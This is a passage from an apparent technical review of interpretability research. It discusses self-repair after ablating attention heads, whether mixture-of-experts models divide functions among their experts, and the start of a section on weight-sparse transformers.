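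One suppressing head can also act as a backup for another. Removing L10H7 often makes the other suppressing head suppress more.

### Ordinary text and a shrinking divisor

These experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead removed single heads while several models read ordinary text, up to a million tokens of it. They defined self-repair as

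$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE,$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's score and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head was contributing 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was partial and very noisy. For a single head, it could vary enormously from one token to the next, and sometimes it more than made up for the removed head, so the prediction improved. It also occurred for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where a layer's heads and neurons run in parallel, so no later head or neuron could compensate.

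The cause there is normalization. Before a model turns its residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number $S$ that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer of such a model,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

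Suppose the right token's score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The score then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The smaller divisor offsets nearly 40% of the drop, even though no other component changes its output.

How often the normalization divisor shrinks when a head is removed depends on the method of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation and every time under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, but they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They point out that this average could partly reflect normalization outweighing the head's whole effect on 30% of the tokens, rather than offsetting 30%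 of the effect on each token.

Rushing and Nanda also looked for the neurons responsible for the rest of the repair. A few neurons accounted for much of it, often by opposing the head in the intact model and opposing it less after its removal. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases, but different neurons did this on different prompts. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

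### Removal as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that later components are always coupled to the component that a researcher removes. On this account, the removal changes the input to a fixed response and does not switch anything on.

The main experiment uses four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) that judge statements true or false. Each statement is paired with another that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, account for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The experiment changes the core's activity in steps and measures how later components respond.

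Let $a$ be a core neuron's activity on a statement and $a'$ its activity on the partner. Setting the neuron to the value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

If the neuron's activity is 8 on a true statement and 2 on the paired false statement, leaving it at 8 is a dose of 1. Setting it to 5, halfway between, is a dose of 0 and removes the information about which statement is true. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1 and reverses that information. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −1.67, so a researcher who means to delete the neuron's signal would instead reverse it more strongly than setting the activity to 2 does.

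This plausibly explains some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. In any ordinary ablation, the dose depends on the prompt, and the researcher does not choose it. When GPT-2 small's two main name movers are mean-ablated, the dose averages near 0, but one of them gets a dose beyond ±1 on 40% of the prompt pairs.

For a later component, the proposed law is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

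Here $E$ is the component's support for the right verdict. To measure it, the experimenters give the component the activity it would have on the partner statement, keep the core under the same dosing rule, and record how far the verdict's score falls. The constant "own" is the support that remains at a dose of 0, and the slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the core's signal affects $E$. If $\gamma$ is positive, the component passes on the core's signal, and the paper calls it a relay. Weakening the core then also weakens the relay, which adds to the damage. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component's support rises as the core weakens, and the paper calls it a counterweight.

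One neuron in Mistral has own = −0.393 and $\gamma$ = −0.398. Its support for the right verdict is $-0.393 - 0.398 = -0.79$ in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0, and about zero at a dose of −1. Neutralising the core therefore produces 0.40 of apparent repair, although the neuron doesn't support the right verdict at any of these doses.

Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. The coupling tended to be stronger when a component's reading weights lined up more closely with what the core writes, so the model's weights roughly predicted which slopes would be steep. This supports the claim that the coupling exists before any component is removed.

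### How far the law goes

The experimenters chose the 81 components, which are neurons and other small units, because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". They fixed the list before running any doses, so they could not pick components that happened to respond well. But because the sample is not random, the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. The task is also very narrow, with one verdict at one position in the prompt.

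The responses were only approximately linear in the dose. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's error by the paper's measure. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off.

A gradual response is still evidence against a backup that stays off until the core's signal falls below some fixed level. But each point on the line averages roughly 500 pairs of statements, so the line would also rise gradually if a backup switched on at a different dose for each pair. These averages cannot exclude that possibility. The paper also acknowledges that it has not ruled out components that are uncoupled in the intact model and respond only to an ablation.

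It then tests the law on GPT-2 small's drink circuit, whose heads earlier researchers had chosen. The core this time is two of the three name movers, and ten heads in the circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them follow the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7 has by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest is −0.127.

Two of the other three heads barely respond. The third is the second suppressing head, and its response is nonlinear because it depends on L10H7 as well as on the name movers. When the experimenters control L10H7 too, its response becomes linear. With different reference values, all ten heads pass the test for a slope. The paper concludes that the heads reported as backups in this circuit were counterweights, and that the ablation removed their opposition.

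### An account that has to balance

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same kind of sentence a month later and found a larger role for backups. They removed retrieval heads, which fetch a name from earlier in the text as the name movers do, and kept an exact account of where the loss went:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the removed heads made to the logit difference. $H$, the harm, is how far the logit difference falls. The other three terms account for the difference between $D$ and $H$. $R$ is the release from copy-suppression heads, which subtract less than before. $B$ is the backup response, the net change in the direct contributions of all the other heads and neurons. $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. Any of the three can be negative, in which case it adds to the harm.

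In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads produced a total repair of 0.97. The backup response supplied 0.51 of this and released suppression supplied 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for normalization. The suppressing heads had been subtracting only 0.41 before the removal, so the 0.32 was most of what they could release. With twenty or more heads removed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the released suppression.

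Another of their experiments, in the Pythia models, separates the two groups more clearly. They hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads while every other component still received it. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as they do after a full removal, while the backup heads' contribution barely changed or fell slightly. Suppression therefore seems to depend directly on the retrieval heads' output, while the backups seem to respond to changes in the wider computation.

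### Two meanings of "backup"

The two studies seem to disagree because they sort components by different criteria. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses the direction of the response, so any component that supports the answer more as the core weakens counts as a counterweight. Gupta and colleagues use a list of copy-suppression heads, so every change outside the list counts as part of the backup response. Four hypothetical components, each raising the right answer's score by 0.3 after a removal, show how much the labels can differ.

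| Component | Contribution before | Contribution after | Label in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* | Term for Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppression head | −0.4 | −0.1 | Counterweight | Release |
| Opposing neuron | −0.4 | −0.1 | Counterweight | Backup response |
| Idle head | 0 | +0.3 | Counterweight | Backup response |
| Helpful head | +0.2 | +0.5 | Counterweight | Backup response |

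Only the first two oppose the answer in the intact network. The idle head is a backup in the ordinary sense, yet it can follow the dose law perfectly. Another Mistral neuron comes close to this case, with own = 0.095 and $\gamma$ = −0.093. It contributes 0.002 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.095 once the core is neutral. The core's signal may be inhibiting a backup or cancelling support from elsewhere, and the two parameters are consistent with both.

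In the drink circuit, one of the seven "counterweights" is the third name mover, which copies the right name to the output. Five more are heads that the paper lists as backups. Their negative slopes mean that they contribute more when the other name movers weaken, as expected of backups.

Gupta and colleagues' criterion errs in the other direction, because their backup response includes any opposing neuron whose opposition weakens, as happened with many neurons in Chinchilla 7B. The 0.51 in GPT-2 XL is therefore an upper limit on the net contribution of spare components only if the other changes in the backup response helped on balance.

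Settling the matter would require measuring each component's contribution both before and after the removal. Gong and colleagues come close to this for the eight published backups in GPT-2 small. In their freezing experiment, the backups' response to the removal contributed 0.57. Removing the backups altogether, instead of freezing them, caused a further loss of about 0.45, so their ordinary outputs were already contributing to the right answer.

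Removing counterweights should do less harm than freezing them, because their ordinary outputs lower the right answer's score. These eight heads don't show that pattern as a group, so as a group they are real backups, though Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of them opposed the right answer until the name movers were removed.

Rushing and Nanda offer the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for such heads. Under this hypothesis, several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing, so a later head does the job. When they fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. The backups also do this on some ordinary text, which fits the idea that training gives them a role in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda note, as evidence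 against the hypothesis, that later components do not seem to compensate for the removal of some basic heads, including those that continue repeated sequences.

The evidence therefore favours a mixture of standing opposition and true backup. Standing opposition explains much of self-repair, and probably most of it in the late neuron layers. The backups in the drink circuit are still spares, although a fixed coupling may well control them.

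### Small models recover more

The share of the loss that a model recovers also changes with its size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. At a deficit of 0.5, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of the loss and finished 0.05 above its original logit difference. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered about a quarter of the loss, and 0.38 remained.

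One reason is that the small model could gain more when its copy-suppression heads subtracted less. Before the removal, these heads were subtracting about 1.1 from the logit difference, a quarter of its intact value, compared with 0.2, or 5%, in the largest model. A second experiment, with new prompts and deficits of about 0.8, gives the full account.

| Parameters | Deficit | Released suppression | Backup response | Normalization | Harm |
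|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Release accounts for most of the repair at 410M and none at 1B, where the backup response more than makes up for the loss. Most of the repair disappears between 1.4B and 2.8B, so the decline is neither steady nor confined to one mechanism. Only one model of each size was trained, and the error bars that Gupta and colleagues report cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The gap between the three smaller models and the three larger ones therefore deserves more weight than any single row.

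At 1B, one head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from other heads, yet freezing it at its ordinary output raised the harm only from −0.23 to −0.13. Freezing the copy-suppression heads as well raised the harm to 0.82, about the size of the deficit. Apparently either mechanism can do most of the repair without the other. This would happen if the suppressing heads respond to the predicted name, because they would keep suppressing it while the backup head supplied it. The share of repair from each mechanism therefore depends on whether the other is active, and a small release in the table does not rule out a larger one when the backup head is frozen.

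The larger models have protective responses too. At 12B, the net response from other heads was only 0.07, but freezing the 34 heads that responded most helpfully added 0.30 to the harm. Other heads may respond harmfully and cancel much of the benefit, which Gupta and colleagues mention as a possibility to test.

### Heads that are damaged but still running

Compression is a more practical kind of damage than ablation. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, so the heads keep working but less accurately. When Gupta and colleagues quantized ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with deliberately poor settings, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Measuring only the output would therefore have badly underestimated the damage.

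In a comparison across Pythia model sizes with better settings, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% at 410 million parameters to 91% at 12 billion, though not smoothly. In OPT, another family of language models, the share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. OPT's larger models also released less suppression at a deficit of 0.5. The replication makes it less likely that the result is specific to Pythia, although both families were tested on the same narrow task.

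The pruning results were less clear. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model, using either random selections or "unlucky" ones that included many of the top retrieval heads. After unlucky pruning, repair was positive but smaller in larger models. After random pruning, it was near zero with no clear trend, perhaps because pruning half of the heads also removes many that would have contributed to repair.

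All of these tests left the copy-suppression heads intact, but a real compression method might damage them. The quantization was also simulated by rounding the weights and then running the model at full precision. The results are a reason not to assume that a large model will tolerate whatever a small one tolerated, but they don't show how much a deployed model would lose.

Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that specialization explains the change with scale. They examined the prediction after each layer and found that the four smaller models favour the right name more strongly partway through than at the end, because later suppression reduces the preference. The two largest models show no such overshoot. They may form the answer more precisely and need less correction, which would leave less suppression to release after damage.

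Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits this hypothesis but does not establish it, because nobody has changed one during training to see whether the other changes too. The overshoot also depends on how it is measured. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name, the average score peaked at the last layer in every model. The hypothesis concerns suppression, so it would not explain why the backup response also shrank.

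### If self-repair is a side effect

McGrath and colleagues conjectured that models have protection against ablation because training might occasionally break components, a kind of natural dropout, so networks able to tolerate the breakage would learn better. Neither they nor the later studies tested this.

Copy suppression improves predictions in the intact model, and normalization is part of the design. Both soften the effect of an ablation even though training never rewarded that, so there is less need to conjecture that models learn to repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was a learned function, but came to suspect that much of it was a by-product of putting the model into a state that no real input would produce.

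Repair that is a side effect still helps the user if it keeps the answer right. But when opposing components weaken, the right answer can regain only as much as they were taking away, unless they start to support it. Training doesn't necessarily preserve this repair either. All six Pythia models chose the right name at least 99% of the time when intact, but the larger ones did so with much less capacity for repair. An engineer who pruned the suppressing heads would see the logit difference on this task rise, and might not notice that the model had lost a source of repair.

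Whether the repair comes from a backup or a counterweight also changes what a weak ablation result means. In the example with the 0.7 counterweight, the first component adds 1 directly, but its net effect on the answer is 0.3 because its presence triggers the counterweight. The ablation measures that net effect correctly. When a backup takes over, however, the small effect of the removal hides how much the component was contributing. The objection that self-repair hides causes is therefore much stronger for backups than for counterweights.

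The same distinction applies to Kerce's control model, where removing heads had little effect. Even if the model did compensate for those heads, the cause could have been weaker opposition from other components rather than backups taking over. In that case, a more modular design could make the effects of removal visible without giving up any backups.

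## Whether separate experts perform separate functions

Mixtures of experts, the design behind many of today's largest language models, let researchers test whether dividing a network into parts also divides its functions among them. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the neurons in a layer. A mixture of experts splits those neurons into many groups, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers choose this design mainly because it lets a model have many more weights without doing more computation per token, but it also gives researchers clearly bounded components that they can switch off. If clear boundaries were enough to isolate functions, one expert might handle Spanish and another chemistry, and removing either expert would leave the model's ability in the other subject intact.

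For a token whose stream holds the numbers $x$, the router gives each of $N$ experts a weight $g_i(x)$, with the weights adding up to 1, and runs only the $k$ experts with the highest weights:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

The layer adds the result $y$ to the residual stream. An expert does nothing to tokens that the router sends to other experts, whereas an attention head acts on every token. But dividing the tokens among experts doesn't necessarily divide the functions, because two experts can learn to perform the same function on different tokens.

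### Equal use and separate functions

Because the router learns alongside the experts, an expert that receives slightly more tokens early in training can improve faster and attract still more tokens, until a few experts process nearly all of them. Mittal and colleagues measured this collapse separately from specialization in their models with artificial rules, because a network can avoid collapse without specializing. For example, a router that chose modules at random would use them all equally, but no module would specialize in a particular rule.

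They also tried giving the router only the identity of the current rule. The modules specialized slightly better but still fell far short of one module per rule. Perfect specialization brought large gains only when there were many rules, so on simpler tasks training may put little pressure on the modules to specialize.

Béna and Goodman found that large modules also tend to duplicate each other when they share inputs. When each of their two modules saw only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on how few links joined the modules. When both modules saw both digits, it depended mainly on module size, and the modules specialized once each was too small to recognize both digits alone. Experts are closer to the second case, since the router can send any token to any expert. Large experts may therefore duplicate each other unless the router sends them different kinds of input.

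### What load balancing does to specialization

To prevent collapse, developers usually add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give it as

$$\text{LBL} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average weight that the router gives it. If each token goes to one expert, an even spread gives a penalty of 1, and sending everything to a single expert with full confidence gives $N$. The penalty also saves time, because experts often run on different processors and an overloaded one holds up the rest.

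Whether the penalty allows specialization depends on which tokens it counts together. Suppose a model sends all code to one of its two experts and all prose to the other. Over a batch that is half code and half prose, the penalty is 1, the same as for an even spread. If the penalty is calculated within each document instead, it is 2, the worst possible value, and the model can lower it only by spreading each document across both experts.

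Most training software calculated the penalty within small batches of a few documents, often from the same domain. When Qiu and colleagues pooled the counts over the whole batch instead, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens, whereas no expert had exceeded 15% before. The model's predictions also improved. To test whether this was because a larger sample gives a better estimate of how evenly the router is using the experts, they also tried a small sample drawn at random from the whole batch. Perplexity fell from 8.167 with the original small batches to 8.038 with the whole batch and 8.041 with the small random sample, so the improvement came from the variety of the tokens rather than their number.

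Weakening the penalty has a similar effect. In a bilingual English-German model, *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that a smaller penalty made routing depend more on the category of text but also made expert use more uneven.

Some functions, such as basic grammar, are useful for almost every token, so each expert may learn its own copy. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) tried to prevent this with a shared expert that processes every token, leaving the others free to specialize. To measure the remaining redundancy, its developers disabled the highest-scoring experts for each token and used the next-best ones instead. The loss rose faster than in a model of an older design, GShard, that had performed equally well when intact. They concluded that DeepSeekMoE's experts were less redundant. This conclusion is plausible, but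 DeepSeekMoE also divided its experts into smaller ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared expert.

A model can be good without shared experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3 removed the shared expert and relied on balancing over the whole batch, which lets common abilities form among the ordinary experts.

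### Keeping a quarter of the experts

Even with better balancing, experts may not specialize by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found in *EMO* that a standard mixture of experts grouped tokens by features such as whether they were prepositions or definite articles. Any document contains many kinds of word, so it needs most of the experts.

They trained a second model with the same architecture to use fewer experts per document. The router averages its weights over the whole document and forms a pool of the experts with the highest averages. Each token can use only experts from that pool. The pool's size varies at random during training so the model does not depend on one size. Unlike the methods that Roland and colleagues or Shilov and colleagues used to make functions removable, this method needs no subject labels.

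Wang, Bhagia and Min then kept only the 32 of 128 experts that the router used most for a given subject. Average accuracy on subject tests fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in the standard model. When they chose the experts at random instead, performance quickly fell to chance as they kept fewer, so it mattered which experts they kept. In this model, the experts grouped tokens by topic, such as health or US politics.

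This is strong evidence that a small group of experts can be enough for a subject if training encourages it. But isolation also requires that removing a group harms its own function and little else. The 96 discarded experts might also have been able to do mathematics, and removing the chosen 32 might have damaged other subjects.

### Six families chosen in advance

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran that test on Command A+, an open-weight model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. Each layer uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, plus a shared expert. They ran labelled texts through the model and recorded which experts the router chose. For each of six categories, they defined a family as the 16 experts with the highest lift, which measures how strongly the router favoured an expert for that category relative to text in general.

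The researchers pre-registered the families of experts and their expected functions, meaning they fixed both before removing anything. This stopped them from trying many groups of experts and reporting only the ones that happened to look modular. To remove a family, they set its router scores to minus infinity, so the router chose other experts.

A family counted as a module if it passed two tests. First, removing it had to damage its own category more than removing 16 random experts did. The threshold was the average damage from about ten such random sets plus two standard deviations. Second, the damage to any other category of the same type (language or capability) could be at most a third of the damage to its own category. A stricter rule required both tests to hold even at the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals. The table gives damage as the increase in loss per token,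 measured on texts not used to define the families.

| Family | Damage to own category | Threshold from random sets | Largest damage elsewhere | Ratio | Basic rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |
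| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict rule. Removing it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Salomone and colleagues repeated the removals on a version of the model with more precise weights, and again only Arabic passed. They conclude that most of the apparent modularity disappears under careful measurement.

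The evidence for an Arabic module is good, but the cases that failed the strict rule are harder to interpret. Mathematics had a lower ratio than Arabic and failed only because its effects were small relative to their uncertainty. The overlap appeared greater on a different measure, where removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on general questions. However, there were only 25 mathematics problems, so the 16-point drop represents four problems.

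Spanish only just passed the basic rule, because removing its experts also harmed Arabic by 0.43. That is below 0.64, the threshold for more damage to Arabic than removing 16 random experts causes. The harm could therefore come from losing any 16 experts, rather than from Spanish and Arabic sharing a function. Subtracting the average random damage from both effects before comparing them would be fairer. The result also depended on the text, since Spanish looked clearly selective on another set of passages.

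The families may be a poor fit to the model. Each seems to be a list of 16 expert numbers that Salomone and colleagues masked in every layer, since they identify the overlap between Spanish and Arabic as experts 30 and 86 without specifying a layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in another. Such a list could miss the right experts in some layers and remove unrelated ones in others, making a real module look less selective.

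Salomone and colleagues checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier research had found separate experts for languages and tasks, and recovered that separation in the routing patterns. This supports their way of finding families, but it does not test whether their removal criterion would identify a module. They also suggest that Arabic separates easily because of its distinct script and vocabulary, while mathematics and code share reasoning steps. But Chinese also has a distinct script, and it failed both rules.

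### Busy experts and important experts

The families came from routing statistics. Many methods for pruning experts also use these statistics, on the assumption that the experts a router uses most matter most. In Command A+, removing up to 32 of the experts shared most across all categories lowered accuracy on a general test by only about 11 points, with no sudden drop.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested the assumption more directly in three smaller models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite). They used four statistics, including how often the router chose an expert and how large the expert's output tended to be. At each of 200 tokens, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest. If the statistic predicted importance, the first removal should have raised the loss more.

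The statistics did not reliably predict which experts were important. In all 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, the effect size was below 0.23 standard deviations, and none met the researchers' statistical criteria. As a control, the researchers ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them on the token being tested. This ranking did predict importance in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect size of 0.231.

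They argue that the control shows their test could detect real effects. But the contrast between the control and the ordinary statistics is slight. In the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE that they tested, one ordinary statistic had a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.36 and failed only because it did not pass a second statistical test. The results rule out a strong relationship between these statistics and importance, but not a weak one.

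They also concern importance per token. If one expert handles ten times as many tokens as another and matters equally on each, removing it will do about ten times as much total damage. Pruning decisions should take that total into account, so frequency of use could still help in choosing which experts to remove. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not show that pruning by these statistics fails.

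They argue that pruning succeeds because early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts works. In OLMoE, which uses eight experts per token, they removed the seven with the highest weights in one layer at a time. Averaged over 500 tokens, the loss rose by less than 0.083 in each of the layers they tested from 0 to 9, an increase of less than 9% in perplexity. In layer 15, the last, it rose by 0.431, or 54% in perplexity. Removing just two experts there raised the loss by 0.155.

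Removing a single expert changed the stream by an average of 0.0041 in layer 0 and 0.1697 in layer 15, about 41 times as much. The small effects in early layers may reflect redundancy, or those experts may contribute little. The many layers that follow an early layer could also compensate for a removal there, whereas no layers follow layer 15. Removing experts from several early layers at once would help distinguish these explanations.

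### The case for specialized experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that researchers have looked for functions that are too broad, and that experts specialize in narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. This would be compatible with the Command A+ results, because a family for all of mathematics might combine many narrow specialists with experts that other subjects need.

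Some of their evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from a few neurons. Across 58 concepts, a single neuron in a mixture of experts often detected a concept almost perfectly, while ordinary transformers usually needed more neurons. But they reported the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave the mixtures of experts many more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which may have made the task easier.

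A probe can also find information that the network does not use. Béna and Goodman found that retraining the full output layer gave excellent results even when the network behind it had random, untrained weights. The readout could measure specialization only after they inserted a bottleneck of five neurons. Herbst and colleagues also examine what experts contribute directly to the output, but this does not show what happens when an expert is missing.

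Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, removed individual experts. Their models have only 76 to 84 million parameters but 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert only reads one pattern from the stream and writes one pattern back. Given the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the model assigned a probability of 15.6% to "brain" as the next word. This fell to 3.9% after they removed one expert in layer 6.

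This is clear evidence that a single expert can have a large effect on one prediction. It is weaker evidence that the expert has a medical function, because the result concerns one word after one prompt, and the researchers chose that expert because the router gave it the highest weight there.

In a broader test, the researchers blocked one expert for each of four categories of words. The total probability of words about time fell by 34% and of geographic words by 23%, but the probability of number words and of connectives such as "moreover" hardly changed. The router rarely chose the experts for those last two categories on the test prompts. For words about time, also blocking up to 99 similar experts did not lower the probability further, so these experts were not acting as backups.

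Ternovtsii and Bilak compared these effects with blocking one random expert, which had no effect. But each layer makes at most 12 selections per token from its 1,024 experts, so a random expert has about a 1% chance of being active on a given token. Blocking an inactive expert has no effect whether or not experts specialize. A better comparison would be to block another active expert with a similar weight.

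Engmann and colleagues made this kind of comparison, since both experts they removed were active on the same token. The random sets for Command A+ fall in between. They had as many experts as the families, but the router probably sent them less of the text in question. Some of the extra damage from removing the Arabic experts may therefore reflect how heavily they were used on Arabic. Removing sets of experts that are used equally on Arabic but have lower lift would control for this.

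### Giving experts roles

A designer could also train each expert for an assigned role. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied classifiers that combine different kinds of input, such as a screenshot of an app and a diagram of its layout. One expert is meant to rely on the screenshot, another on the diagram, a third on information that both contain, and a fourth on information available only from the two together.

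They tested whether these roles improved explanations that rank parts of the input by importance. If a ranking is accurate, hiding the highest-ranked parts should reduce the model's score for its chosen answer much more than hiding random parts. On the app data, the difference between the two reductions was 16.45 without roles and 13.21 with them, so roles alone did not help. Training the experts to have less similar internal activity gave a difference of 17.53, and combining this training with roles gave 29.05.

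The combined result varied greatly across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.44. Kim and colleagues also tuned the strength of the separation to maximize this measure on validation data, which they could not do for the models without separation. Still, the pattern fits the earlier experiments in which separate modules did not take on separate functions by default.

Another test used artificial data for which the right expert was known. When the answer depended on combining two inputs, the expert for combinations received 16% of the routing weight without the extra separation and 27% with it. An equal split among the four experts would give each 25%, so even with the extra separation the right expert received only slightly more than an equal share.

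Competition may help experts develop roles without anyone assigning them. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made groups of neurons compete for inputs, and their activity came to correlate with particular classes. The paper also reports that forcing the weights into separate clusters reduced accuracy without producing meaningful roles.

### Repeated data and dropout

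Training conditions can change how much a model depends on each expert, even when the architecture stays the same. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a fixed total amount of text but varied how many times they repeated it. They silenced one expert at a time and measured the increase in loss on new text, which they call the knockout cost.

In models with 80 million active parameters, training on the same text 32 times instead of once multiplied the median knockout cost by 1.1 with 16 experts and by 2.3 with 128. In larger models, dropout lowered the knockout cost at every level of repetition and reduced how much repetition raised it. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a training setting that moves a network between specialization and redundancy.

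Jha and colleagues suggest that experts memorize the repeated text. The router settles early, and by the end of training more than 95% of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next. Each expert therefore sees much the same small share of the data on every pass. Dropout would counteract this by making it risky to rely on any one part of the network. They think it does so by changing what the experts learn rather than by making the router more flexible. Their evidence on the router is unclear, because they report both that dropout does not affect how firmly the routing settles and that routing was less settled with dropout at 64 repetitions.

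They describe a larger rise in loss after removing an expert as greater specialization. A larger rise does mean that the rest of the network compensates less for the missing expert, but it doesn't show that each expert has its own function. Overfitted models also tend to be overconfident, so almost any disturbance might raise their loss more than it would for other models. Adding random noise of the same size as an expert's output would show how much of the rise comes from this general sensitivity. Measuring the rise separately for each subject would show whether different experts handle different subjects.

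The models that were damaged more by knocking out experts also made worse predictions. At 32 repetitions, the mixtures of experts predicted new text less accurately than ordinary transformers with the same number of active parameters, although they had been more accurate when no data was repeated. Repeating data is therefore a poor way to make a model easier to take apart, even if it makes the experts specialize.

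Dropout might make removing an expert less harmful to performance, either by creating backups or by spreading each function thinly across experts. Removing pairs of experts could show which. Jha and colleagues also trained models with a method that randomly silences whole experts, and it reduced overfitting too. Removing pairs from those models would be a particularly direct test of whether networks learn to replace a missing expert when experts are repeatedly silenced during training.

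## What sparse and modular training costs, and whether its explanations are true

When a layer is divided into experts, each expert is still densely connected inside, and the experiments on experts suggest that these divisions only partly separate functions. A more drastic way to encourage isolation is to remove nearly all the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. This makes it harder for training to spread a concept across many neurons.

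The circuits in these models are unusually small and clear, but the models need far more compute than ordinary ones. A later replication also raised doubts about whether circuits found this way describe what the model actually does.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually reduces the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest in its matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

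To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. Their circuits are made of much smaller parts than the 26-head circuit for the drink sentence. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes.

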